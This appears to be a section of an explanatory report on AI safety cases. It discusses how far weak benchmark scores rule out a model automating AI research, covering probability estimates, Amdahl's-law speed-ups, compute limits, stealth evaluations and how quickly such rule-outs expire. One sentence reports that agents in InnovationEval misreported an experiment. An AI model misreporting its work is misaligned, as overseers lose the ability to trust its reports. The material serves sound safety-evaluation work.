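If a poor scaffold made capable models fail 40% of the time, the test would fail 80 capable models along with the 640 incapable ones. The probability that a model with the same failing score is capable would then be 80/720, or 11%, about seven times the original 1.5%. The rate at which incapable models pass matters much less. If they passed 40% of the time instead of 20%, the original 1.5% would rise only to 2.0%. An evaluator with limited time should therefore use it to make sure that a capable model would pass.

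Human baselines help to estimate how often a capable model would fail. Experts failed to improve on the starting solution in 18% of the eight-hour attempts on RE-Bench. If a capable model failed as often, a failure by this standard would lower the probability that the model is capable from 20% to about 5%. Experts failed to match the reference solution in 76% of attempts. If matching it were the pass mark, a failure would lower the probability only to 16%, even if every incapable model failed. A low score on a test that most experts fail is therefore weak evidence that a model is incapable.

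Several failures are stronger evidence than one only if their causes are at least partly independent. With the poor scaffold, an incapable model is twice as likely to fail as a capable one. Five independent failures would lower the probability that the model is capable from 20% to less than 1%, because they would divide the odds by 2⁵ = 32. But if all five tests used the same poor scaffold, they might all fail for the same reason and leave the probability near 11%. Barrett and colleagues found a similar problem in Google DeepMind's stealth tests, which were less independent than their number suggested.

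Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely, which is why Barrett and colleagues used verbal grades. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the same claim about real use. Goemans and colleagues still suggest attaching a probability to each claim in a safety case, because a yes-or-no claim doesn't show how confident the developer is. Even rough numbers can help developers see which assumption needs more work.

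Doubts about the argument add up quickly. If the conditions of necessity, elicitation, no other route and unchanged deployment each had an independent 90% chance of holding, all four would hold only 66% of the time. The argument would then have a 34% chance of not supporting its conclusion. That is not the chance that the model is capable, since it may be incapable even if the argument is bad. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes how confidence can fall towards zero when a case depends on many claims, and suggests supporting a single claim with several different arguments. For example, a company could combine a test of inability with restrictions that would still work if the test were wrong.

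### Why a strong score does not prove the opposite

If a task is necessary for AI research, every model capable of the research can pass it, but a model that passes may still not be capable of the research. Writing working code is necessary for most AI research, but many people who write excellent code have never designed a good experiment.

In the original example, 190 of the 200 capable models would pass, and so would 160 of the 800 incapable ones. A pass would raise the probability of capability from 20% to 54%, which is a large change but far from proof. If developers trained models to be better engineers without improving their judgement, 60% of the incapable models might pass, and a pass would then raise the probability to only 28%. When nearly every model passes, as the best ones do on RE-Bench, the result hardly changes the estimate.

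In the Princeton study, agents did all the engineering for two research projects but still produced papers that the original researchers rejected. Chan, Padarath and colleagues write that benchmark scores can show that automation is getting closer, but perhaps not how far away it is. They also point out that most benchmarks test agents working alone, although people and agents may do better together.

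Even success at real research would not establish how fast AI will improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Their estimate rose to only 18% in scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

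### Replacing researchers, replacing engineers and speeding up research

How much a weak score matters depends on which claim about automation it is used to refute. To replace researchers, a model has to do everything from choosing the question to deciding when to stop. To replace engineers, it has to write, run and repair experiments that someone else has planned. To speed up research, it only has to save people more time than they spend instructing it and checking its work.

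| Claim about a model | After repeated failure on ordinary engineering, with good elicitation | After repeated failure on open-ended research, with good engineering |
|---|---|---|
| It can replace researchers | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| It can replace engineers | Unlikely | Still possible |
| It makes researchers faster | Still possible | Quite likely |

In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its judgement about which goals to pursue. This description fits the right-hand column.

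Fully replacing human researchers would have by far the largest effect. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading company's existing computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if models reached expert level at today's running costs. A company that only has good AI assistants still depends on its few thousand staff for every important decision. Evidence against full replacement is therefore valuable, but provides little reassurance about the pace of research.

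### Faster research without better judgement

Saving time on part of a job speeds up the whole job by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where *f* is the share of the original working time that the faster part took, and *s* is how many times faster that part has become. The formula is known as Amdahl's law, after a 1967 result about computers that split a calculation between several processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the idea to work with AI, with the novel part of a task as the part that does not get faster.

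Suppose that engineering takes 60% of researchers' time and agents make it ten times as fast. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 46, with 40 days of judgement and 6 of engineering. Research is then about 2.2 times as fast (100/46), even though the agents contribute nothing to the choice of experiments. The researchers spend 87% of their time on judgement, which AI cannot do.

| Share of work affected | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
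|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |

An agent can save time even if it fails more often than it succeeds. Suppose a task would take a researcher four hours, and an agent completes such tasks 46% of the time, OpenAI's October figure for tasks of two to four hours. The researcher spends 15 minutes on instructions and checking, and does the work by hand when the agent fails. The average time is 0.25 + 0.54 × 4 = 2.4 hours, so this work goes about 1.7 times as fast. If such work makes up 60% of the research, the research as a whole goes 1.3 times as fast.

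The gain depends heavily on how easily the researcher can recognise a failure. If instructions and checking took two hours, the researcher would spend an average of 4.2 hours and would be better off without the agent. A program that crashes is easy to reject, but it could take far longer to discover that an agent has misreported an experiment, as the agents in InnovationEval did.

### What could limit the speed-up

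The remaining human work will limit the speed-up, but the formula already includes this, since 40% of the work stays at its old speed and the speed-up can never exceed 2.5. The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. Kwa considers a stricter case in which research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding took half of researchers' time and became instant, they could at most double their output of both code and other work.

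But Anthropic's code output per person grew eightfold, so fixed proportions cannot be the whole explanation. AI may have sped up the other work too, or researchers may be using extra code as a partial substitute for it, for instance by running five rough experiments instead of planning one carefully. Such substitution would make the speed-up larger than the formula predicts. Much of the new code may also be worth little, and Kwa suggests that some of it is only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. That would make the speed-up smaller than the amount of code suggests.

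Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how the same limit could apply to AI training. Suppose the compute needed for training is the sum of what two processes use, and AI improves only one of them. Progress is fast at first, but it stalls once the other process accounts for nearly all the compute. Some improvements also have a natural ceiling. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. Growth would therefore speed up only for a time, unless AI also began to improve whatever was holding it back.

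Computing power is a more serious limit, because working faster does not give researchers more chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a formula like Cotra's, but with exponents of 0.55 for labour speed and 0.45 for experimental computing power. If researchers work 2.2 times as fast with the same chips, methods improve 2.2^0.55 = 1.54 times as fast. On this estimate, better methods account for about two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, so overall progress is (2/3 × 1.54) + 1/3 = 1.36 times as fast as before. Redwood Research considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, which gives a range of 1.2 to 1.5.

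The evidence on how tightly computing power limits research is mixed. Chan, Winter and colleagues explain that the limit depends on whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs or whether small experiments can still predict what works at full scale. Some steps also take a fixed amount of time, and a large training run can last three months or more. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that extra agents will be of little use unless a company can divide research among many agents and combine the results.

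These objections reduce the gain but do not remove it. A model with no research judgement could still make AI progress somewhat faster, though that is not yet the runaway process that worries many researchers. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without any more people or chips if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual figure is about 9% since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising.

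### How long a rule-out lasts

A test result applies to one model in one set-up, and both can change within weeks. None of the Anthropic staff surveyed in February 2026 thought that Claude Opus 4.6 was likely to become able to replace an entry-level colleague within three months. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that when Anthropic asked about Claude Mythos Preview two months later, four people gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that further discussion would have lowered that number, but even if two of the four had changed their minds, the staff would no longer have been unanimous.

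*Safety Cases* recommends a margin of safety so that a result stays valid for longer. This means showing that a model is far from the dangerous ability, for instance because it also fails easier versions of the task. Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of 10 hours, and a company judges that dangerous research ability would require at least 80 hours. The gap is three doublings, which would take 21 months if horizons double every seven months, but only about 11 months at the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling.

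Measurement errors and better scaffolds can use up much of that time. If METR's human task times were too short by a factor of 2.3, a possible error discussed earlier, the model's true horizon would already be 23 hours, and the gap would close more than four months sooner. A better scaffold that doubled the horizon would take off another 3.6 months, leaving less than three. Barrett and colleagues took three months to review a single safety case, with each reviewer working about a day a week, so a company could receive such a review after the result had expired.

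The size of a margin is also hard to judge. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that scores can usually rank models correctly but cannot measure the distance between them. A score of zero seldom means complete inability, and a small rise in score may reflect a large rise in ability, or the reverse. If ability were proportional to METR's time horizon, the increase from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 for Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it. On a logarithmic scale, the same increase is little more than one doubling. A company that is halfway to a threshold on one scale may therefore be almost there on another.

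A date alone is therefore a poor way to decide when a weak score no longer counts as evidence. In its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind assumed that if a model stayed below the alert threshold for a critical capability level, models developed before the next regular test would not reach that level either. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case also state what observed behaviour would make it invalid. For AI research, a company could agree in advance to retest after any scaffold change that substantially raises scores, or once agents choose experiments that work out as well as those its researchers choose.

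*Safety Cases* rates inability arguments as potentially strong but expects them to stop working as AI systems become more useful. Companies are deliberately training models to do AI research, which is the ability the models must lack for the argument to hold. A company that relies on inability therefore needs replacement safeguards, such as monitoring and limits on what agents may change, to be working before the scores rise. If it starts building them only after a model passes, it will have a capable model and no safety case until they are ready.
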